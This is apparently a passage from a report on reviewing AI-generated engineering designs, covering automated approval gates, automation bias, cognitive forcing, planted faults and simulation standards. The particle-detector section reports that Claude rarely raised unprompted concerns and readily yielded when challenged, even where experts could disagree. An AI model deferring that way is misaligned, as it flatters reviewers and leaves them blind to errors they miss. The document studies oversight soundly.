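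The information shown next to a verdict also affects how well people review it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried ten ways of helping people judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. People relied too much on the AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. For the sentences where the assistant was least confident, showing only the search results and quotations it had found helped people when it was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as people gained practice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise reports that people detected fewer AI errors with an explanation that recommended a decision than with the source document alone. By analogy, "208 MPa, limit 276 MPa, pass" gives the bracket's reviewer a verdict, while the customer's request and the list of loads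 would be evidence.

A label can also stay in use after the checking behind it has changed. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course material, finds that students treated an "expert-verified" label as a substitute for checking the material themselves. It warns that such a label could remain when there is too much material for the experts to check or when a new AI model produces different kinds of output. In a design pipeline, "passed simulation" could similarly mean less if somebody replaces the LLM that writes the simulation models but leaves the approval step unchanged.

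### A floating wind foundation

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Engineer, a pipeline with an automated gate, developed mainly at Zhejiang University in China. The system designed a steel foundation to hold a 20 MW floating wind turbine nearly upright in open water. Human experts at an outside body then reviewed and approved the design.

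An LLM first turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the relevant rules into a structured specification. The system then uses a published reference platform to define where steel may go. Topology optimisation lays out the steel within that space, using a filter to prevent checkerboard patterns. To scale this layout up to 20 MW, the system keeps the heights the same and starts by multiplying the horizontal dimensions by the square root of the power ratio. Going from 5 to 20 MW, for example, would double the widths.

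A particle swarm optimisation search then adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses to use as little steel as possible. In operation, the platform's tilt must not exceed 5 degrees on average or 10 degrees at its peak. Its natural frequency must avoid the frequencies at which the rotor shakes the tower, and strength and fatigue damage must stay within set limits. Quick linear calculations replace most of the full simulations during this search. Zwind, a program that simulates wind, waves, structure and controls together, tests the design in operating and extreme conditions.

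When a step fails, the system applies a repair from a predefined set. If a solver doesn't converge, one repair is to relax its tolerance. The run can then finish, but the result may contain a larger numerical error, and later checks use that result.

Yu and colleagues compare the design with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project that took more than 200 researchers and engineers two years to develop. The AI-generated foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, and its unit cost is 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, compared with 19,800. Both savings are 8.1%, probably because the team estimated the cost from the steel. Multiplying TuQiang's unit cost by the ratio of the steel figures gives 18,197 yuan. If the unit cost also covers the turbine, moorings and cables, it would not fall in proportion to the steel in the foundation. The steel comparison is between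 a concept and a more developed project, and any steel that engineers add during detailed design would reduce the saving.

The last check is a scoring program called the Automated Reviewer, which takes a few minutes per candidate and runs no simulations of its own. It scores each candidate out of 100 in five categories and combines the scores with fixed weights.

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Steel per megawatt | 30% |
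| Unit cost | 25% |
| Capacity | 15% |
| Ease of construction | 15% |
| Fatigue life | 15% |

A candidate passes with a total of at least 85 and no category below 60. Since 70% of the weight is on capacity, steel and cost, a design with full marks in those three and only 60 for construction and fatigue would score 88 and pass. Earlier steps do require the design to meet every strength, tilt and fatigue limit, but those steps rely on the simulations, and the Automated Reviewer has no independent way to find an error in the simulations. The reviewer mostly favours light and cheap designs, which have less steel to spare if a simulated load is too low.

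### What one approval can show

Yu and colleagues calibrated the Automated Reviewer on 11 real floating wind projects. They also scored the same projects against published rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores (1 would mean that both put the projects in the same order). With only 11 projects, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. They also report close agreement for 89% of projects, which cannot be a share of 11, since 9 of 11 is 82% and 10 of 11 is 91%. The figure may instead refer to the 55 category scores, since 49 of 55 is 89%.

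The team then applied to the China Classification Society for an Approval in Principle for its highest-scoring candidate, which had 91 points. Classification societies set technical rules for ships and offshore structures and check designs against them. An Approval in Principle confirms that a concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules. A panel of experts asked three rounds of questions, the first about the overall design and its stability, the second about strength and fatigue, and the third about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team answered with further analyses and revised the design, and the society issued the certificate.

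This is better evidence for a design than passing a simulator check alone. Experts from outside the team examined the design, and their three rounds of questions suggest that they did not simply accept the simulated results. The system's logs also helped the team trace each question to the calculation behind it. But if the panel worked from the team's calculation reports and did not build its own model, both the system and the panel could have missed an error in Zwind.

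Yu and colleagues go further and say that the certificate shows the Automated Reviewer to be a "faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". They conclude that the system can now explore thousands of candidates and rely on the Automated Reviewer for routine decisions. One approval cannot support that conclusion. The team submitted only the best of several candidates that passed the internal screening. Nobody knows how many of the others the society would have rejected, so the rate of false passes is unmeasured.

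Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, a study of an AI agent at an aerospace manufacturer, give a formula for how much a perfect record can establish. After k successes in k trials, the lower bound on the true success rate, with 95% confidence, is

p = 0.05^(1/k)

The bound is 5% for one success in one trial, because a single submission would succeed 5% of the time if the society approved only one in 20 such designs. Ten approvals in ten submissions would raise the bound to 74%, and 29 in 29 to 90%. The bound also assumes that the trials are typical. A top scorer is not a typical candidate, so its success is even weaker evidence about designs that barely reach 85.

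The team submitted no design that had failed the gate, either. The society might also have approved a design that scored 70 after similar questions and revisions. This is likely because the team set the threshold of 85 at the 90th percentile of projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved projects scored below it. The gate separates light, cheap designs from ordinary ones, and its calibration included no design that a regulator had turned down.

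The team revised the design after it scored 91 and before the society approved it. The paper gives the topics of the three rounds but not the changes that followed. The gate may therefore have selected a concept that needed only minor changes, or it may have let through serious faults that the team later corrected.

Yu and colleagues are more careful about the design itself, stating that the approval does not replace detailed design, inspection during construction or final approval. Their simulations do not resolve breaking waves, slamming forces and some other extreme effects, which would require wave-basin tests or computationally demanding flow simulations. Any claim that the platform would survive a typhoon would require a full-scale prototype. The system also handles fabrication limits only approximately, through instructions to the LLM. It produces no plans for lifting the parts in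 the shipyard and no weld maps, although the fatigue calculation covers welded joints that nobody has yet designed in detail.

### Errors that the reviewer has to ask about

A human reviewer can find errors that no simulator would report, as a long conversation about a particle detector shows. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude suggested a complete detector for a proposed 91-kilometre collider near Geneva, and a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California then questioned it part by part. Nobody simulated the design, so no passing result could influence the review.

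The physicist's questions led to six major changes. For example, Claude had proposed measuring particle energies with liquid argon, and the physicist asked how thick the cooling vessel would be. Particles would lose energy in the vessel before reaching the argon, which cancelled the advantage of using it, so Claude switched to crystals. Claude had also chosen an advanced technology for the muon detectors, but its strengths were irrelevant at this collider, and simple plastic bars replaced it. The physicist also corrected an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two.

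The most instructive error concerned the luminosity monitor, which measures how many collisions the machine produces by counting electrons and positrons that scatter at small angles. The count depends on the position of the monitor's inner edge, which must be known to within 7.5 thousandths of a millimetre. Claude proposed using the scattered particles to check that position. But if the count rises, the same data can't show whether there were more collisions or the edge moved. The physicist asked how the events being measured could also check the monitor, and the plan changed to use separate position sensors. A simulation of the monitor could have run without exposing this circular reasoning, because each part would have worked as described.

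This kind of review depends on the reviewer asking questions. Young reports that Claude rarely raised concerns about parts of the design that the physicist had not challenged, and rarely defended its position when challenged, even on questions where experts could reasonably disagree. A second human expert would have had different blind spots and might have objected unprompted. An assistant that follows the reviewer's lead tends to miss what the reviewer misses and is likely to agree when the reviewer is wrong. Later editing also turned up inconsistent numbers and unsupported claims left over from the conversation.

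Young describes one conversation between a physicist and a model in April 2026. The model could not search the web, and newer models have since overtaken it. The case therefore shows what kinds of errors can escape, but not how often they would escape a current system.

### Two engineers and one agent

At GKN Aerospace in Sweden, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues watched two engineers supervise the same agent in different ways. The task was to prepare the loads for a strength analysis of a structure at the rear of a jet engine. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, read the company's procedure, wrote code and ran the company's load-processing tool.

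The new data from the engine manufacturer differed from the previous delivery in four ways. A different file format and new names for the attachment points would have stopped an ordinary script or the later simulation. The other two could have caused silent errors. The loads were in imperial units, as in the bracket example, and the manufacturer had asked for all forces in one direction to be multiplied by 1.04. Omitting that factor would make those forces about 4% too low. If they caused all the stress in a part, a calculated 270 MPa would really be 281 MPa, so a part that appeared to meet a 276 MPa limit would actually exceed it.

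The first engineer, who had used such agents before, asked for a plan, approved its seven steps, and checked the script and results at the end. The second, who had not, asked for one step at a time and checked each result before moving on. Both got the same correct result. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues see the second engineer's approach as a sign that people can supervise an agent and learn the task at the same time.

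The comparison cannot show which approach catches more errors, because the agent handled all four differences correctly and neither engineer had a mistake to find. The agent also made no errors in ten further runs on the same task. By the study's formula, ten successes in ten runs put the lower bound on the success rate at 74%, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The task was also easier than it would have been in ordinary use, because while developing the case the team added steps that the company's procedure had left out and experienced engineers knew from practice. An agent working from the old document would have had to guess those steps, and a reviewer who compared its work with that document would not have noticed if they were missing.

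## Oversight practices and the evidence for them

Researchers have measured only a few of the technical practices that might catch the errors described so far. They have tested most of the human practices on tasks other than engineering design, such as labelling images, writing programs and predicting incomes, so the results may not carry over to engineers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine experiments and none in four, and those four all used experts doing their own kind of work. Crowdworkers paid by the task have less reason to check an answer than an engineer who has to sign off on it. But Parasuraman and Manzey found over-reliance in experts too.

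### Approving the specification first

The misread "500 lb" is easiest to catch before any simulation runs. The LLM writes out its interpretation of the request, and the customer or an engineer approves it. This statement should show each value in a familiar form next to the customer's own words, such as "500 N, the weight of about 51 kg" beside "500 lb". It should also list what the request leaves open, such as vibration, welding and how far the tip may sag. This takes minutes for a bracket. Ghanem, writing about software security, assigns the review to whoever owns the requirement, because later checks of the product against the specification can't catch an error in the specification itself.

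People can also approve a restatement without thinking about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second had to consider what would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often. The difference from the what-if group was statistically significant, but the difference from the group with no prompts was not.

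A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, reversed the order of all four groups for accuracy, putting the assumptions group last. It also showed people doing better on the tasks with errors, although they did worse in the raw data. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in that analysis. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that prompts work better than plain approval, and it had no group that skipped the plan.

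### An independent model and a second solver

An independently built reference model can catch errors in the set-up. Another engineer builds a second simulation model from the customer's request, without looking at the existing one, and the two are compared. In the factory simulations, this method caught 32 of 45 planted defects, more than any other, but it requires a full second modelling job.

Like two AI reviewers, two engineers can fail on the same requests. Ghanem gives the chance that an error gets past both the builder and the checker as

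P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the builder makes an error on a given request, t is the chance that the checker misses it, and E is the average over all requests. The covariance, Cov, is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same requests. Suppose half of all requests are clear and half are ambiguous. The builder gets 2% of the clear requests wrong, and the checker misses 10% of those errors. For ambiguous requests, the rates are 18% and 70%. The share of all requests that end in an undetected error is then (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.70) / 2, or 6.4%, and nearly all of these requests are ambiguous. Multiplying the average rates, 10% and 40%, would give only 4%. Asking the customer what they meant would probably prevent more undetected errors than adding a third modeller.

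Checking a design with a second solver addresses numerical error and simulator exploitation. An engineer runs the winning design under the same loads in another program, ideally one with different elements, time steps or contact rules. A design that scored well because of a quirk in one program, as checkerboards did, should lose its advantage in the other. A more detailed model can also reduce the winning design's advantage, as Steglich's did with the stent.

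Only the finalists need to be rerun in a second solver. At two hours per run, ten stents would take 20 hours of computing, plus the work of transferring the models. But a second solver would also accept 500 N and use the handbook strength of unwelded metal unless somebody changed it. If the two programs disagree, the engineer still has to find out which is wrong. The stent is a single case, so it doesn't show how often a second solver would change which design ranks first.

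### Checks that software can enforce

Checking that a simulation obeys conservation laws and physical limits takes almost no effort. In the factory study, these checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors, and nearly all 16 were the same known mistake. A failed check is a good reason to reject a run, but passing is only weak evidence that the design is right, because the checks can't detect a consistent simulation of the wrong problem.

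Forced re-simulation prevents reliance on simulation results that no longer apply to the current design. Instructing agents to rerun the simulator after each change helps, but in the DWSIM experiment they still made a second change before rerunning it in 26 of 120 attempts. A software lock is more dependable. When a simulation runs, the software calculates a fingerprint of the design file, the specification and the simulation model, and stores it with the result. It then blocks the release of any design whose current fingerprint doesn't match. The lock requires another run after every change, and it doesn't detect errors in the simulation model, so a design that passed because the model was wrong will pass again.

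### A margin that grows with the search

A design that has beaten many others needs a wider margin because of the optimizer's curse. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates. If the errors are independent and normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the largest of N errors averages σ × m_N, where m_N is the expected highest of N standard normal draws. For example, if measurements showed that a simulator's stress errors had a standard deviation of 5 MPa across brackets, the largest error would average 5 × m_N MPa.

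| Candidates searched | m_N | Margin | Highest stress to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 MPa | 276 MPa |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 MPa | 268.3 MPa |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 MPa | 263.5 MPa |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 MPa | 259.8 MPa |

The margin is larger than necessary when the candidates differ a lot in quality, because the best one is then often selected for its actual quality. It offsets only the average effect of selection, so it supplements the usual safety factor. In the bracket, stress is inversely proportional to the square of the bar's depth, so reducing it from 276 to 259.8 MPa requires a bar only about 3% deeper.

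The rule requires a σ measured on real parts, and it doesn't cover errors that all candidates share or errors that are rare and very large. It follows from theory, and there is no evidence yet that it improves real design searches.

### Prototypes and staged tests

A physical test can expose a wrong load, missing physics and simulator exploitation, even if nobody suspected them. But the test has to be based on the original request. A technician who takes the load from the specification would hang 51 kg on the bracket, and it would hold. The customer's load is 500 lb, or 227 kg, which would make the bracket fold immediately.

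Testing for slow failures is expensive. A machine that reverses the load 50 times a second needs 116 days to reach 500 million reversals. Engineers therefore work in stages, so that a design that fails early never reaches the costly ones. They might start with samples of the welded alloy, then load one finished bracket, then run several through repeated loads, and finally put a few into service with regular inspections. They need to test several copies because one good prototype is weak evidence that the next copy will work, as Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit showed.

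Building a few randomly chosen candidates along with the winner is also useful, because testing the winner alone can't show why it fell short of its prediction. If all the candidates fall short by a similar amount, the simulation model probably contains an error that affects all of them. If the random ones perform as predicted and only the winner falls short, the search probably selected a design that the simulator wrongly favoured.

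The clearest measurements of what physical tests add come from Di Gianluca's group, which found in synthesis tests that only 6 of 34 compounds formed as predicted. That rate is weak evidence about brackets, because engineers understand the physics of brackets far better.

### Judging before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing, which is meant to counter automation bias, makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer, usually by having them commit to their own answer first. An engineer who first calculates the bracket's stress from the customer's letter gets 927 MPa, and then has to explain why the screen shows 208 MPa. Nobody can work out a stent with 1,650 dimensions in advance, but an engineer can write down which loads and types of failure a proper analysis has to include.

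The evidence for cognitive forcing is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists it among the methods with a positive effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes it as more reliable for one-off decisions than explanations are, but also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

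In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) tested forcing with 34 people who wrote staff-support answers with an LLM. Forcing improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm done by the LLM's invented statements. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even where the two conflicted. The equivalent in a design office would be a report that gives both 927 and 208 MPa for the same quantity.

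*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives a reason to hold back the AI's recommendation even if people score equally well with it. Participants who saw recommendations said yes on weaker evidence. The truss experiments had engineering students decide first, but included no comparison group that saw the AI's suggestion straight away.

A company can go further and never show the reviewer the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if the two disagree. The study recombined more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing data sets, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and hotel reviews, rather than running the procedure live. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It needed the second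 person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. The procedure did 10.4 points better in those cases and 11.9 points worse where the AI was wrong. At those rates, it helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time in the ten data sets.

For design review, though, a majority vote can be a bad rule. Suppose a human reviewer misses half of all flawed designs, an AI reviewer misses 30%, and their errors are unrelated. Both miss 15% of the flawed designs and they disagree about another 50%. If a second human who also misses half casts the deciding vote, half of the disputed designs are released. In total, 40% of the flawed designs get through, compared with 30% for the AI reviewer alone. If engineers instead hold every disputed design until they have found the reason for the dispute, only the 15%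 get through. This delays more of the sound designs, and engineers have to spend time on them.

### Paying for checks

People may also skip checks because checking doesn't pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule for a rational person, who accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort the person spends, γ is the reward for a correct decision and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a check takes an engineer two hours, and the difference between a right and a wrong decision is worth 20 hours to the engineer personally. Then λ / (γ + β) is 0.1, and the engineer will accept the AI's design unless P_H exceeds P_AI by more than ten percentage points. If the company would lose 2,000 hours to a flawed part, it would want the engineer to check whenever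 the gap exceeds 0.1 percentage points.

In one experiment, 180 people labelled distorted photographs under one of three pay schemes. For each photograph, they either accepted the AI's label or chose one themselves.

| Pay for a correct label | Accepted the AI's label | Accuracy | Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p either way | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
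| 3p, plus 6p for solving it when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant, but the effect of the targeted bonus was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference that small arises by chance more often than not. Their tests appear to count each person many times. Accuracy rose more, from 49.9% to 57.3%, on photographs that people tend to label more accurately than the AI, though that could also be chance. People with the targeted bonus also completed fewer photographs, 23.6 on average instead of 25.4.

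The last column of the table partly reflects honest agreement, since a person who solves a problem correctly will often match the AI. But some participants admitted choosing to solve photographs just to collect the bonus. An engineering firm that paid for every "independent check" could also expect some engineers to choose to do checks just for the payment.

It may be safer to make checking easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Protected hours for review would reduce that effort, as would linking each value in the specification to the line of the request it came from.

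### Planted faults and unaided practice

When real flaws are rare, reviewers become less attentive and nobody knows how many flaws they miss. A company can slip designs with known flaws into the review queue and count how many of those flaws the reviewers find. It needs a reliable list of these designs so that none of them gets built.

A programming experiment comes closest to testing this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed its automatic checks, or passed them despite a silent defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

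Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. If alertness fades that fast, planting one fault a week would achieve very little. But the 11 tasks came from only six people. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

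Giving reviewers feedback on their results may matter more. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round, then saw the results of their work and fixed 18 of 35 in the second. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

Good faults for testing reviewers are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The original set was far too easy, and making better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Faults planted in a design queue should likewise include brackets whose analysis omits fatigue, as well as brackets that are too thin. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) suggests starting from a verified case, making one known change, and having the reviewer recalculate from the inputs to find it.

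Companies also need a fair number of known faults to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

Seeing errors can also make people use a tool less without making them better at checking it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool fail at one, three or five out of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. The tool would be worth up to 45 cents if it worked nine times in ten and 25 cents if it worked half the time, so participants were right to bid less when it failed more, but their bids fell by much less than its value. They had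 to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have lowered all the bids.

In unaided practice, engineers regularly do some designs without AI to preserve the skill that checking requires, giving up the time AI would have saved. The programming experiment supports this indirectly. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill therefore seems to help more than familiarity with the tool. But the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether practice sessions would turn beginners into advanced programmers.

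### What the reviewer sees

After their drone experiment, Xu and colleagues recommended showing designers fewer options at a time. They also suggested showing performance figures first and pictures later, so that designers don't reject an odd shape too soon. They link the poor results with 8 and 16 options to research that puts the limit of working memory at around four to seven items, but their experiment doesn't support any particular number. Someone also has to choose the shortlist. If they choose by the simulator's score, the reviewer sees the designs most likely to have benefited from the simulator's errors, so it makes sense to include one or two chosen for being different.

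A reviewer should also see what the simulation left out. For the bracket, the line under the score could be "one steady load of 500 N; request states 500 lb; fatigue, weld, heat and deflection not simulated". This takes little work if the pipeline generates the line from the simulation model, but people will stop reading a list that is the same for every part. The closest evidence is about chatbots. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, and whether expressions of doubt helped depended on their wording. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists displaying the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Naming a missing load case therefore seems more likely to help than a general "85% confident".

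Explanations can create false trust in AI answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and 25 people saw each type of explanation.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
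| No explanation | 54% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 74% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 68% |

Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the differences in the middle column could easily be chance. The one-sided argument mainly made people agree more, and most of the extra agreement was with correct answers. It did not help with a reviewer's job of stopping flawed designs. Arguments on both sides look more promising but need a larger test.

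Other experiments had mixed results on whether explanations reduce reliance on wrong AI answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people said they used the explanations, but they relied on wrong answers as much as people who were given no explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from a law school entrance test, people overcame 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers with explanations and 27.5% without them.

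Five experiments with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, suggest one way to reconcile these results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation would meet that condition if it gave the bracket's load, the line of the request the load came from and the formula, but not if it only praised the design.

Adding more AI advisers does not always help. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people make yes-or-no predictions, for example about a person's income, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI models. Each model was right 70% of the time. In two of the three tasks, people did better with three advisers than with one, and their accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one in any task.

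People are more likely to abandon a right answer when AI models unanimously disagree with it. Those who started with the right answer kept it 60% to 75% of the time when one model in a panel of three agreed with them and the other two were wrong, but only 21% to 42% of the time when all three disagreed. An engineer with a well-founded worry about fatigue might likewise drop it after reading three AI reviews that all pass the design. LLMs also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The engineer should write the worry down before reading the reviews.

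### Forty hours of expert time

No team has the resources to apply all of these practices to every candidate. Suppose one request produces 200 candidates, and a team with 40 hours of expert time will build one of them. Suppose also that one specification in ten contains a serious error, which spoils every candidate, and that 20% of the top-scoring designs have a flaw of their own that the simulator missed.

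Assume that a 12-minute look finds 10% of such flaws and a full day's review finds 70%. A day spent on the specification before the search finds 80% of its errors, and the team corrects them. If a reviewer rejects a finalist, the team moves on to the next one, which is just as likely to be flawed. The chance that the accepted design has a flaw of its own is then

q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

where q is the share of finalists with a flaw and c is the share of flaws that the review catches. This gives 18% for the short look and 7% for the full day. Adding the specification errors gives these totals:

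| Use of the 40 hours | Chance that the built design is flawed |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes on each of 200 candidates | 27% |
| 8 hours on the specification, about 10 minutes on each candidate | 20% |
| 8 hours on each of five finalists | 16% |
| 8 hours on the specification, 8 hours on each of four finalists | 9% |

The second row is based on the generous assumption that ten minutes work as well as twelve. All the rates are invented, and the best split depends on them. If only one specification in 100 had a serious error, the last two rows would be 8% and 7%, and the day spent on the specification would hardly matter. That day also has to come before the search, because correcting the specification afterward means running 200 simulations again.

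Spreading the hours makes more sense if the company will build all 200 designs, say for 200 different customers, because there are then no finalists and each design has its own specification. Twelve minutes is too short to review a stress analysis, but a reviewer can use it to compare a customer's letter with the load in the specification.

The ratings below describe how well the evidence shows that each practice works, which is not the same as how sensible it is.

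| Practice | Failure addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a restated specification | Misread or missing requirements | Weak: one writing experiment with an unclear result |
| Independent reference model | Errors in the simulation model | Moderate: planted defects in factory simulations |
| Second solver for finalists | Numerical error, simulator exploitation | Weak: good reasons, few cases |
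| Conservation and limit checks | Simulations that contradict themselves | Moderate, but blind to a wrong problem |
| Forced re-simulation | Out-of-date results | Moderate for instructions; a lock works by design |
| Margin that grows with the search | Optimizer's curse | Theory only |
| Prototypes and staged tests | Missing physics, wrong loads, exploitation | Strong for predicted materials, few cases for AI-designed parts |
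| Judging before seeing the answer | Automation bias | Mixed, mostly outside engineering |
| Independent human and AI judgments | Automation bias | Moderate for accuracy outside engineering; worse when the AI is wrong |
| Incentives for checking | Too little effort | Moderate for less reliance, weak for accuracy; image labelling |
| Planted faults | Fading attention, unknown catch rate | Weak: one small programming experiment |
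| Fewer candidates per reviewer | Overload | Weak: drone designs, number of options not isolated |
| Limits and assumptions beside the score | Unnoticed omissions | Weak and mixed: chatbot answers |
| Explanations | Answers that are hard to check | Mixed; can raise agreement without better checking |
| Several AI advisers | One adviser's mistakes | Mixed; unanimous wrong advice backfires |
| Unaided practice | Loss of skill | Weak: a correlation among programmers |

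## Engineering standards, professional duty and law

Companies mostly decide for themselves which of these practices to adopt. The outside rules that affect the decision come from simulation standards, the professional duties of licensed engineers and the European Union's AI Act.

### Evidence for an intended use

NASA developed its simulation standard partly in response to the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. It binds a project only if a directive or contract cites it, but NASA strongly recommends it for decisions that could significantly affect human safety or a mission's success.

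A team that follows the standard records what its model is for, what it leaves out and the conditions for which it has been validated, which NASA calls the domain of validation. Before each new use, the team compares the proposed use with the permitted ones. A bracket model validated only for a steady load therefore can't be used as evidence about vibration, even if the same program can simulate both.

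The team then rates its evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. The table shows two of them.

| Level | Validation of the model | Match with the proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All results agree with measurements on the real system over its whole operating range | Within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | All important results agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment | Within the domain of verification, with minor differences from earlier uses |
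| 2 | Some important results agree with measurements on a representative system | Within the limits of what the model can run, with moderate differences |
| 1 | The team has checked only the concept behind the model | Right type of model, but a first use or one very unlike earlier uses |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

A more detailed simulation can take the place of measurements, but only up to the level it has reached itself. Agreement with Steglich's stent model would therefore count as level 2 only if that model had met the level 2 conditions. NASA also advises against combining the factors into one score, because a high rating on one can't make up for a low rating on another. The Automated Reviewer for the wind foundation combines its own categories in this way.

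NASA sets no minimum level, so each project chooses its own thresholds and must report any shortfall to decision-makers. It must also report the uncertainty in the results, in numbers or in words, or state that no estimate exists. A team could therefore rely on a poorly supported simulation and still comply if it disclosed the weaknesses, but a report containing only "208 MPa, limit 276 MPa, pass" would not comply.

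One of the factors, input pedigree, covers the misread "500 lb". To reach level 2, a team has to trace most of its input data to formal documents. NASA also describes a simple check in which the software writes every input to a log file and someone compares the log with the intended values. The comparison would reveal the error if the intended values came from the customer's letter, but not if they came from the LLM's specification.

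NASA also suggests rating from 1 to 5 how much a decision depends on the simulation. If nobody has tested the new part or anything like it, and no other model exists, the rating is 5. Credible results from another model lower it to 4. Limited tests of the real part, together with ample tests of similar parts, lower it to 3. A company that accepts AI-proposed shapes based only on a simulator's results has a rating of 5.

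NASA leaves the technical details to professional bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME's V&V 40, for medical devices, ties the evidence to the risk. The more a decision depends on the model, and the more harm a wrong decision could do, the stronger the evidence has to be. ASME's V&V 20, for fluid flow and heat transfer, provides a way to calculate how far a model may be off, which also works for the bracket:

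E = S − D

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. The three uncertainties come from the numerical solution (which the grid convergence index helps to estimate), from inputs such as the load and dimensions, and from the measurement. The model's own error probably lies within u_val of E. Suppose the simulation gives 208 MPa, strain gauges give 216 MPa, and the uncertainties are 3, 6 and 4 MPa. Then E is −8 MPa and u_val is 7.8 MPa, so the model probably underestimates the stress by between 0 and 16 MPa.

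This result applies to the tested bracket and load. V&V 20 leaves engineers to judge how far the result applies to other conditions.

### Thousands of candidates outside the tested range

Suppose a company has validated its model on plain brackets 12 to 16 mm deep. An AI system then proposes 5,000 brackets with ribs, holes and curves, and 4,000 of them fall outside the tested range. NASA allows the company to simulate those 4,000, but it must attach a warning to the results explaining which limit the design exceeds, by how much, and how this is likely to affect the results.

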